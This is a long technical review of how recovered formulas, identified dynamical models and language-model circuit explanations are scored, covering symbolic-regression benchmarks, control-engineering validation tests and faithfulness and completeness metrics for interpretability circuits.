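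Checking equivalence is difficult. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide it for all formulas, and a computer algebra program may reject a correct answer because it fails to simplify it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore also tried a numerical check, which evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points and tests whether their difference or ratio stays constant. Unlike an accuracy test on measurements, this check involves no noise, so even a small missing term should show up. On a set of physics formulas, the algebraic and numerical checks both classified every pair correctly. The numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average and the algebraic one 2.55, so the benchmark uses the numerical check. The non-equivalent pairs were made by replacing a variable $x_0$ with $x_0 + 1$, a fairly obvious change, so the perfect result is weak evidence that either check would catch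 subtler differences. Cranmer, whose automated equality checks failed, graded the formulas in his own benchmark by eye and looked at the whole front.

Partial credit is a compromise between these two standards. The tree edit distance counts the node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into another. Changing $(x+y)\times z$ into $(x+y)+z$ takes one edit. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide the number of edits by the number of nodes in both trees, which gives 0.1, while Jacobson and colleagues divide by the number in the true tree only, which gives 0.2. The Jaccard index divides the number of subexpressions that the two formulas share by the number that appear in either, here 4/6. For $x^2$ against $x^2 + \log x$ it is 3/5, a mediocre score for structure, although the formula was nearly perfect on accuracy.

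Experts can judge a formula using knowledge that none of these measures include. Even without seeing the true law, a physicist would reject the tea formula that predicts cooling to 0 °C in a warm room. But experts may also prefer a familiar formula to a correct one, and a formula's readability is not evidence that it is true.

Symbolic equivalence and tree distance require the true formula, so they are useful for testing a search program on solved problems but not for checking a new discovery. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that the program that best recovers known laws is the most credible one for finding unknown ones. This is a sensible way to choose a program, but success on known laws gives only indirect support to any particular new formula the program returns. The same limitation will apply to circuit-finding methods tested on networks built to contain a known circuit.

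### How the benchmarks came to disagree

Early developers tested their programs on formulas of their own choosing, so nobody could compare the results. In 2021, William La Cava and colleagues introduced SRBench, which compared 14 methods. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts 130 SRBench problems with a known formula and 122 without. SRBench tested whether methods recovered the formula when it was known and how well they predicted the data when it wasn't. Each method used its own measure of complexity, so those numbers weren't comparable. *Scaling Up* instead counts the nodes left in a formula after algebraic simplification.

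Other flaws emerged as researchers used the benchmark. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the problems without a known formula were variations on a single synthetic family, which biased the results. It also cites a criticism that the physics problems, most of which come from Richard Feynman's lectures, used uniformly sampled, standardised values that did not resemble real measurements. Once the formulas were public, developers could also tune their programs to them. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) repeats a 2024 warning by Radwan and colleagues that benchmarks lose their value when researchers optimise for them instead of for scientific use.

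SRBench++, a 2024 successor, tested fewer methods, using artificial datasets that were each designed to test one ability: accuracy, resistance to noise, selection of the relevant variables, extrapolation or interpretability. Experts rated the interpretability of the formulas. Scientists can learn more about what a method is good for from these separate tests than from one overall ranking.

Large language models brought a different difficulty, since a model trained on physics textbooks can reproduce a law without using the data. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent this with 239 problems of two kinds. Some rewrite a known law in an unusual form by solving it for another variable, as if one asked for the time when the tea reaches a given temperature. Others add an invented but plausible term to a familiar model. One population problem takes standard logistic growth, which slows as the population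 nears a ceiling of about 97, and adds a term proportional to roughly the cube root of the population.

A language model, GPT-4o, judges whether an answer is equivalent to the true formula once the numerical constants are removed. This tests only structure, so a Lorenz system with 26 in place of 28 would pass. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the judge agreed with human evaluators on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. The remaining disagreements, about seven, are a lot for a benchmark on which many programs recover only a handful of formulas.

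Aldeia and colleagues' benchmark, SRBench 2.0, moved back towards measuring prediction. It runs 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets, fits them on three quarters of the data and measures $R^2$ on the rest. It plots the share of runs that reach or exceed each possible $R^2$ threshold. No method performed best on all datasets. Half of the datasets concern laws and empirical relationships from science, including the data behind Hubble's and Kepler's laws, and some of these come from the benchmark that Cranmer graded by eye. Different studies can therefore use the same data to test either recovery or prediction. The held-out test is very weak for Kepler's data, which has six rows, so only one or two points are held out.

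ERBench, the 2026 benchmark by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, measures recovery again, and its test formulas are secret. Developers can train and tune their programs on 10,000 public formulas, including 5,303 synthetic ones and 3,757 from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The ranking uses 1,000 other formulas, for which developers receive only data points. They run their programs on their own computers and submit the results to a website. For every request, the website shuffles the order of the problems, data points and variables, accepts one submission, and reports only average scores. This makes it hard to work out the secret formulas by repeated guessing. Computing times are hard to compare because developers use different hardware.

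### How often programs recover the secret formulas

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five programs with their default settings, and used ordinary linear regression as a baseline. PySR, Operon and gplearn evolve formulas. DSR trains a neural network to propose formulas, rewarding it when they fit the data well. E2E is a transformer trained in advance on many formulas and their data.

| Method | Recovery rate | Jaccard index | Average edits needed |
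|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.29 | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 0.05 | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0 | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0 | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0 | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 0.25 | 14.6 |

Only PySR recovers a substantial share of the formulas. The partial-credit columns are harder to interpret. Linear regression recovers nothing, yet its formulas need barely more edits than PySR's and fewer than every other program's, because they are short and contain few wrong parts to delete. PySR's incorrect formulas may not be close to the truth. Kahlmeyer and colleagues take its Jaccard index of 0.49 to mean that these formulas still share about half their components with the truth, but that average includes the correct formulas. If those all score 1, the incorrect ones average only about 0.28, almost the same as linear regression.

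A closer study of PySR on the public physics formulas suggests that formula size is the main obstacle. PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Recovery also fell with more noise and rose with more data. On a separate set of 40 physics formulas, PySR's recovery rate rose from 96.5% with five samples per variable to 100% with 80. These formulas were evidently easy, since UDFS, an earlier program by Kahlmeyer and colleagues that systematically enumerates small expressions, recovered all 40 at every sample size.

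Where the samples lie can matter as much as how many there are. Programs such as PySR and DSR move towards formulas that already fit fairly well, and the range of the data affects which formulas fit. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave two programs of this type 100 evenly spaced points from $e^{x} - x^3$, on an interval ten units wide, and found that recovery changed as they shifted the interval. Pretrained transformers were more fragile. Even on $x^2$, three of them lost accuracy sharply once the data moved outside their training range. Enumeration avoids this dependence because it tries small expressions regardless of how promising they look, but the number of expressions grows at least exponentially with the number of operators.

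A recovery rate therefore depends on the program, its settings, its data and the formulas it is tested on. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that programs tuned to their benchmark might become biased towards tidy laws and struggle with messier relationships.

### Good structure, bad score

A search can also find the right formula and discard it. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Good Structure, Bad Score". The search proposes a structure with blanks for the constants, an optimiser fills them in, and the resulting error becomes the structure's score. The score should be the lowest error the structure can achieve, but the optimiser may not find the constants that achieve it.

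Suppose the true formula is $y = 3\sin(5x) + 2$ for $x$ between 0 and 20, and the search correctly proposes $a\sin(bx + c) + d$. If the optimiser starts with every constant at 1, the proposed wave has the wrong frequency and is almost uncorrelated with the data. Small changes to $b$ hardly help, so the optimiser reduces the error mainly by shrinking the wave. It can then get stuck with $a$ near 0 and $d$ near 2, at an error of about 4.5. The one-node formula $y = 2$ does equally well, so the correct ten-node structure is left off the front. SINDy avoids this problem because it finds its coefficients directly by least squares.

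Wang and colleagues' remedy, SAGE-Fit, uses least squares wherever it can. Once $b$ and $c$ are fixed, $a$ and $d$ are linear coefficients, so the optimiser searches over two constants instead of four. SAGE-Fit also chooses starting points whose predictions differ, because different constants can define the same function, as in $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(x + 2\pi)$. It keeps eight of 100 candidates and improves each.

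One study examined how often poor fitting changes a search, using the records of LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes the structures, on 129 problems from LLM-SRBench. It refitted each rejected candidate and the formula that was the best at that moment. On average, 22% of the rejected candidates then had the lower error. The average was 6% for physics and 48% for materials science, and the highest figure for a single search was 66%. These figures don't show how often the search discarded the right formula, because a rejected candidate that fits better may still be wrong, especially if it has more constants.

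The recovery results are more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced only the optimiser in PySR and kept the search settings and the 30-minute limit. They also refitted the original version's final formulas with SAGE-Fit, so that any gain would reflect better guidance during the search and not just better constants at the end. PySR's symbolic accuracy rose from 3% to 8% in chemistry, 13% to 29% in biology, 0 to 2% in physics and 4% to 16% in materials science. Overall, it rose from about 5 to 15 of the 129 problems, while LLM-SR improved from about 10 to 16. The gains in individual fields are often only one or two problems, which chance or the language-model judge could explain, but these are less likely to explain PySR's overall improvement.

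Another test compared optimisers on 200 candidate structures from real searches. A standard optimiser with one starting point ended with more than three times the best known error on 70% of them. Giving it several starting points reduced this to 54.5%. SAGE-Fit reduced it to 9.5%, though it took about 0.6 seconds per candidate instead of 0.2. Wang and colleagues chose candidates that had improved a search or became competitive after refitting, so the failure rate for ordinary candidates may well be lower. Even so, when a formula has constants inside sines or exponentials, its absence from PySR's front is weak evidence against it. An experimenter who suspects a particular law can fit it separately from several starting points before ruling it out.

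## How do control engineers judge a model identified from data?

Benchmarks for symbolic regression can compare a recovered formula with the correct one. A control engineer who models a furnace from records of its fuel supply and temperature usually can't make that comparison, because nobody knows the furnace's true equation. The engineer instead checks whether the experiment was informative, whether the model's errors still contain a pattern, and whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use. Most of the theory behind these checks concerns linear systems, whose response to two inputs added together is the sum of their responses to each input alone.

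### The identification loop

*Parametric Identification of Dynamical Systems*, lecture notes from the University of Siena based on Ljung's textbook, describes identification as a loop. The engineer designs an input, applies it to the system and records the output. The engineer then chooses a class of models and a measure of fit, and a computer finds the best-fitting model in the class. If this model fails validation, the engineer can revise any of these steps.

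The usual measure of fit is the mean squared prediction error,

$$V(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(y(t) - \hat y(t \mid \theta)\big)^2$$

where $y(t)$ is the measured output, $\theta$ lists the model's parameters, and the prediction $\hat y(t \mid \theta)$ uses only measurements from before time $t$. This can be a very easy test. If a thermometer gives a reading every six seconds, a model in which tea never cools is wrong by only about 0.3 degrees per reading, even for tea at 80 °C. Simulation is harder, because the model receives the input but not the measured outputs and has to build on its own earlier predictions. In simulation, the same model would keep the tea at 80 °C for ever.

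A model can fail validation for reasons other than a wrong model class. The University of Siena notes list three: the optimiser may not have converged, the measure of fit may be unsuitable, or the data may not contain enough information. Ljung gives an example of the first, using an enzyme equation much like the one in SINDy-PI. Minimising the prediction error directly is difficult because few starting points lead to the best fit. Rearranging the equation as SINDy-PI does turns the problem into ordinary least squares, but noise can then bias the answer.

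### An input that varies enough

Suppose a system's output depends on its last two inputs:

$$y(t) = b_1\,u(t-1) + b_2\,u(t-2)$$

If the engineer holds the input at 1, the output is always $b_1 + b_2$. An output of 4 could mean that the coefficients are 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 100 and −96. All these models have zero prediction error, and a longer recording doesn't distinguish them. But if the engineer switches the input from 1 to 0, the next output is $b_2$ alone, and subtracting it from 4 gives $b_1$.

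Engineers call an input persistently exciting of order $n$ if no fixed weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero, apart from the sum whose weights are all zero. A constant input has order 1 but not order 2, because $u(t-1) - u(t-2)$ is always zero. A single sinusoid, according to UC Berkeley's *Parameter Convergence* (2016), has order 2 but not order 3. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) gives an equivalent test, which is that this matrix must have an inverse:

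$$R_n = \begin{bmatrix} R_u(0) & \cdots & R_u(n-1) \\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ R_u(n-1) & \cdots & R_u(0) \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $R_u(\tau)$ is the average of $u(t)\,u(t-\tau)$. For a constant input of 1 and $n = 2$, all four entries of the matrix are 1, so it has no inverse.

In general, the input's order should be at least the number of parameters that describe its effect on the output. The MIT notes prove that this is enough for a standard class of linear models, provided the input doesn't depend on the output. Feedback breaks that assumption and can also make the data less informative. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C produces an almost constant temperature record, so normal operation may be a poor time to collect data.

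For noise-free linear systems, theorems specify how varied the input must be. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2004), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, proved that one recording is enough to reconstruct everything a system with $n$ internal states can do over $L$ steps, if the input is persistently exciting of order $n + L$. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved that this order is also necessary if the same input is to work on every controllable system, meaning every system that its input can steer to any state. For any input of lower order, they construct a system and a starting state for which the data are insufficient.

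A particular system may need fewer samples than the general condition requires. In one two-state example, three samples are enough for a stretch of one step, whereas the general condition requires at least five. But an engineer who doesn't yet know the system can't tell whether fewer samples will be enough.

Pillonetto and colleagues observe that deep learning often relies on data collected in advance and seldom includes experiment design in the modelling. Circuit researchers can write their own prompts, so their counterpart to persistence of excitation could be a set of prompts varied enough to distinguish the candidate explanations. If every prompt repeats "Ada" ten tokens after its first appearance, a head that attends to the earlier "Ada" by matching the token can't be distinguished from one that always attends ten tokens back. Varying the gap would distinguish them, but the theorems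 above would still not guarantee a unique answer, because a transformer is not linear.

### Patterns in the errors

The prediction errors of a fitted model, $\varepsilon(t) = y(t) - \hat y(t)$, are its residuals. If the model has captured everything predictable, the residuals should be white noise, which means that each one is uncorrelated with all the others. They should also be uncorrelated with past inputs. The engineer checks these two properties by calculating

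$$\hat R_\varepsilon(\tau) = \frac{1}{N-\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{N-\tau} \varepsilon(t+\tau)\,\varepsilon(t), \qquad \hat R_{\varepsilon u}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N-\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{N-\tau} \varepsilon(t+\tau)\,u(t)$$

for a range of delays $\tau$. A large value of the first, for the whiteness test, means that earlier errors help to predict later ones. A large value of the second, for the cross-correlation test, means that the input still affects the output $\tau$ steps later in a way that the model doesn't include. Neither value will be exactly zero in a finite recording. For white residuals, the correlation at any one delay should stay within about $\pm 2.58/\sqrt{N}$ in 99% of cases, and the same limits apply to the cross-correlation if the input is white too.

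Suppose the true system is

$$y(t) = u(t-1) + 0.1\,u(t-2) + e(t)$$

where the input switches at random between 1 and −1 and the noise $e$ has a variance of 0.04. A model with only the first term explains 95.2% of the variance in the output. Even the true equation would explain only 96.2%, so the average error gives little reason to reject the model. But the residuals have a correlation of 0.45 with the input two steps earlier, and with 1,000 readings the 99% limit is about 0.08. The whiteness test doesn't detect the missing term, because with a random input $0.1\,u(t-2)$ looks like a little extra noise.

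If a slowly changing draught disturbs the temperature of a furnace, the model's errors will correlate with each other but not with the fuel supply. The model may then be right about the effect of the fuel and wrong only about the disturbance, which is acceptable for some uses.

*Residual Analysis* (2005), a help page for the System Identification Toolbox, describes a function that tests residual correlations at delays of up to 25 steps. It advises users not to accept a model if the correlations go "significantly" outside the 99% limits. The word "significantly" matters because even a perfect model has about a 22% chance of crossing the limits at least once in 25 independent checks. The tests also detect only linear relationships. If the model lacked a term in $u^2$ and the input varied symmetrically around zero, equally large positive and negative inputs would produce the same error, and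 their contributions to the cross-correlation would cancel out. To detect the missing term, the engineer would have to test the residuals against the squared input as well.

A circuit also has residuals, which are the differences between its output and the whole network's output on each prompt. One proposal is to check whether these differences correlate with properties of the prompts, such as their length or the number of names in them, as well as averaging them into a faithfulness score. Because there is no measurement noise, we have no reason to expect these residuals to be white. Checking whether the large ones occur on a recognisable kind of prompt is more useful than testing for whiteness.

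### Different matrices, same behaviour

Engineers often describe a system using internal states that they can't measure. A linear state-space model has the form

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

where $x$ lists the states. Take a model with two of them:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

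The two states decay independently, the input drives both, and the output is their sum. If the system starts at rest and receives an input of 1 for one step, the outputs that follow are 2, 0.7, 0.29 and so on.

Now use the sum and the difference of the two states as the new states. The matrices become

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} 0.35 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.35 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B' = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C' = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

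In this version, each state influences the other, the input enters only the first state, and the output depends directly on only the first state. The same brief input still produces outputs of 2, 0.7 and 0.29, and the two models give identical outputs for every other input.

The same is true of any invertible change of coordinates $z = Tx$. The new matrices are $A' = TAT^{-1}$, $B' = TB$ and $C' = CT^{-1}$, and the response to a brief input is unchanged because the $T$s cancel:

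$$C'(A')^k B' = CT^{-1}\,(TA^kT^{-1})\,TB = CA^kB$$

Rich input-output data therefore identify the matrices only up to such a transformation, as Shakouri and colleagues note. An engineer can't tell from these data whether the first state influences the second, but can find the decay rates, because both versions of $A$ have the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.2.

A model may also have more states than it needs. If both states in the first version decayed by a factor of 0.5, the outputs would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and a model with a single state could produce the same sequence. A minimal realisation is a state-space model that reproduces the input-output behaviour with the fewest possible states. Its input can steer the states to any combination of values, and its outputs are enough to work out what the states were. Any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates.

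Knowledge from outside the data can fix the coordinates. If the engineer knows that the two states are the temperatures of the tea and the mug, this rules out using their sum and difference as the states. Ljung calls a model with such physical structure a grey-box model. Such models can be hard to fit. In tests on linear models with three states and six physical parameters, searches from random starting points found the best fit between 0% and 18% of the time. One remedy he describes is to identify a model in arbitrary coordinates first, then search for the physical parameters and $T$ together.

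Transformers permit a similar change. Apart from some rescaling steps, a researcher could rotate the space of the shared running total and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing the network's predictions. One proposed check for circuit explanations is whether they still hold after such a rotation. This check would rule out a claim about the 37th number in a token's list, but not the claim that one head uses what another head wrote.

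### Good enough for a purpose

Ljung also favours reasonable approximations over the truth in *Models of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, a chapter of his textbook, where he adds that a model can serve its purpose even if its user doesn't believe it is true. Early identification theorists had hoped to converge on the true system, but the field turned towards useful approximations in the 1980s.

One reason to prefer an approximation is that a false model can predict better than the true one. If the model class contains the true system, Pillonetto and colleagues give the expected squared error on new data as roughly

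$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{m}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $m$ the number of fitted parameters and $N$ the number of readings. With 100 readings, a true model with ten parameters has an expected error of $1.10\,\sigma^2$. Suppose a three-parameter model leaves out some weak effects, which adds 2% to the error. Its total is about $1.05\,\sigma^2$, so it is the better predictor. With 1,000 readings the true model wins, at 1.01 against 1.02. (The formula assumes far more readings than parameters, which is not the case for many neural networks.)

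The required accuracy also depends on what the model is used for. A model used to design a controller mainly has to be accurate at the frequencies where the controller acts, because feedback corrects many of the remaining errors. In forecasting, no such feedback corrects the model's errors.

By adopting this standard, engineers give up the assurance that the model describes the mechanism, or that it will work in a different job. Ljung illustrates the danger with an example by Enqvist:

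$$y(t) = u(t) + 0.01\,u(t)^3$$

This system has no memory, as its output depends only on the present input. But for one particular bounded input, the best linear approximation does have memory, and it responds to slow changes far more strongly than the real system. The approximation may predict well while the input's statistics stay the same. An engineer who took it as a description of the system would wrongly conclude that the system has internal dynamics, and would make bad predictions for other inputs.

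Explaining a system or altering one of its parts therefore takes more than a model that predicts well. A circuit that predicts a network's answers well enough for one researcher might still be inadequate for another who wants to remove a behaviour by editing two attention heads.

### When nobody knows the true equation

Outside benchmarks, equation discovery faces the same problem as control engineering, because the true equation is unknown. Hvatov and Titov (2023), in *Towards true discovery of the differential equations*, propose a way to assess equations in this situation. They run an evolutionary search many times and record which terms appear, with what coefficients and in what combinations. They record combinations because two similar terms may each appear in half of the equations but never together, and separate counts would not show that they are substitutes. They summarise these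 records in a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another. They then draw sample equations from the network, solve them and compare the spread of the solutions with the data.

They tried this on historical records of hares and lynx, using 30 sampled equations. One group of equations was close to the standard predator-prey model:

$$\dot u = 0.560\,u - 0.028\,uv, \qquad \dot v = -0.828\,v + 0.026\,uv$$

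where $u$ is the number of hares and $v$ the number of lynx, with several extra terms that Hvatov and Titov treat as noise. A second group described the populations as changing at locally constant rates, though one of its constants was 0.85 with an uncertainty of 9.17. The first group's main coefficients were within about 1% of published values on average, compared with 8% for ensemble SINDy. Hvatov and Titov themselves say that these percentages show nothing, because real data of this kind have no "right answer". Their method is also slow, taking hours on complex problems where ensemble SINDy takes minutes.

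Agreement between runs is only moderate evidence for an equation. If every run uses the same measurements and estimated derivatives, a mistake in either can produce the same wrong term each time. *Towards stable real-world equation discovery with assessing differentiating quality influence* (2023) concludes that on real data the choice of differentiation method matters more than the choice of discovery method. *Differentiation methods as a systematic uncertainty source in equation discovery* (2025) therefore compares several differentiation methods, running the search 50 times for each equation, and includes a case in which the exact equation was not known beforehand.

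Solving the equations is a more independent check than counting terms, since an equation can match the estimated rates while its solution drifts away from the measured populations. For the hares and lynx, an experimenter could make this check stricter by using the control engineers' methods of leaving some years out of the search, predicting the populations in those years, and testing whether the errors rise and fall with either population.

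## How are circuit explanations scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Like control engineers, circuit researchers usually have no right answer to compare their result against. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the network's behaviour remains. Many still use the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality set out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022).

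### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A logit is the raw score a network gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They measured the model's success by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

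The circuit contains 26 attention heads, most of which carry out a simple procedure. One group detects that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this to shift the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the only other name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They left all the MLP layers working, so the circuit is an account of the attention heads only. Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally, and $F(M)$ for that of the whole model. Faithfulness requires this gap to be small:

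$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It came to 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness is a stricter requirement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads could be faithful and still leave out parts that keep the behaviour going. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of components, $K$, from both the circuit and the whole model, and requires the results to stay close for every $K$ within the circuit:

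$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Even if $K$ can only contain whole heads, 26 heads give about 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a greedy search for the widest gap. The first two kinds gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

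Minimality requires every component $v$ to make a difference in at least some circumstances. For each one, there should be a set $K$ that makes this quantity large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every component passed, although the smallest effects were only around 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the whole model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but random knockouts easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the less complete explanation.

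### Normalised scores

Recent studies often put these scores on a common scale. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the average logit difference, $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is a good one.

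Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 3.0 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or about 0.83. If ablating the circuit leaves the network with a logit difference of 0.8, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. Both scores depend heavily on the empty circuit. If its logit difference were 2.5 instead of 0.5, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 0.5, although the circuit's logit difference is 86% of the full model's in both cases.

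Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. This can happen when a circuit omits heads that make the right answer less likely, and GPT-2 small has a few of those. A score of 1.3 is as much of a mismatch as 0.7. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps scores at 1, which stops higher scores from inflating the average but records them as perfect matches.

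The same study shows why scores should be compared with a random baseline. It reports completeness on a reversed scale, where 100% is best, and averages over circuits of different sizes. Its best circuits scored above 99%, but randomly chosen features scored between 78% and 90%, so a score of 85% would show very little.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and the logit difference is 4 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1, yet it leaves out B, which the network also uses. Ablating A from the full network reveals the omission, because B still produces a difference of 4. The normalised completeness score is therefore 1, the worst possible value.

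The right circuit contains both heads, but a minimality test that removes only one head at a time would reject it. Removing A changes nothing while B is working, and the same is true of B, so each head looks unnecessary. The minimality formula therefore allows the researcher to remove a set $K$ first. If $K$ contains B, then removing A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

The normalised completeness score is a weaker test than the original because it removes the whole circuit at once. For example, a network might have a name mover, a backup head that copies the name only when the name mover is missing, and an earlier head that supplies a signal both of them need. A circuit made of the earlier head and the name mover has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating this circuit leaves the backup without its signal, so the completeness score is 0 and the circuit looks perfect. The original test would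 also ablate the name mover alone. The network would then still score 4 and the circuit 0, which shows that the circuit is missing something. Whether a dormant backup belongs in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for, but anyone who wants to remove the behaviour by editing the network has to know about the backup.

### What replaces a missing signal

Ablation usually replaces a signal with zero, an average, or the signal's value on another prompt (resampling), and each replacement removes different information. Suppose a head's output encodes both that a name comes next, which is true of every IOI sentence, and that the name is "Mary". Zero ablation removes both facts. Mean ablation over sentences with other names removes "Mary" but keeps the fact that a name comes next. Resampling also keeps that fact, but may insert a different name, such as "Naomi".

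*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero also has no special meaning in the network. If a neuron's value normally varies between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on its being near 10. Setting it to zero moves it ten times further from its average than it normally goes. One alternative the paper lists is optimal ablation, which replaces the value with whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

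The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which doesn't depend on the text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces each position with an identical one, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit using resampling but graded the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and their search methods seemed inaccurate. When Miller and colleagues graded against the resampling circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

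Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than these. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and reports that even part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy.

### Components, connections and averages

A researcher can ablate whole components or individual connections. Suppose a head sends its output to 300 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Scoring by component leaves the head's normal output going to all 300 components, while scoring by connection preserves only the connection in the circuit.

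*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a copying task in five language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its circuits were sets of selected connections, and keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But when Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit, they got substantially higher scores by keeping only the selected connections than by keeping whole components, presumably because some of the extra connections worked against the right answer. The median score was well over 100% when they specified the circuit's connections at particular token positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Other reasonable settings gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two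 had used the same settings.

The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and higher scores when the first name in the sentence was "John" than when it was "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an automatically discovered circuit. The search used only sentences that name the indirect object first, but the circuit's faithfulness was −0.12 on those sentences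 and 0.20 on sentences with the opposite order.

### Logit difference or the whole distribution

The logit difference compares only the candidate answers. The main alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the full model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

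The two measures can favour different circuits. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. The first circuit's divergence from the model is about 0.0008 and the second's is about 0.49, so the first matches the model much more closely. But the first gives "John" the higher probability, so a researcher who looks for a large logit difference, or counts matching answers, would choose the second.

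### When the worse circuit gets the better score

These choices would matter less if they raised or lowered every circuit's score together, because researchers could still tell which of two circuits was better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores support such comparisons. It compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither gained by keeping more of the network, and checked whether the more faithful circuit also reproduced the network's answers more often.

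They used four language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), Docstring (completing Python documentation) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). They added ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small networks with built-in mechanisms. Their main faithfulness score was the KL divergence on 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was better by $Q$, the percentage of its answers on 100 other prompts that matched the intact network's, with resampling outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was the percentage of correct answers. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ had the better faithfulness score.

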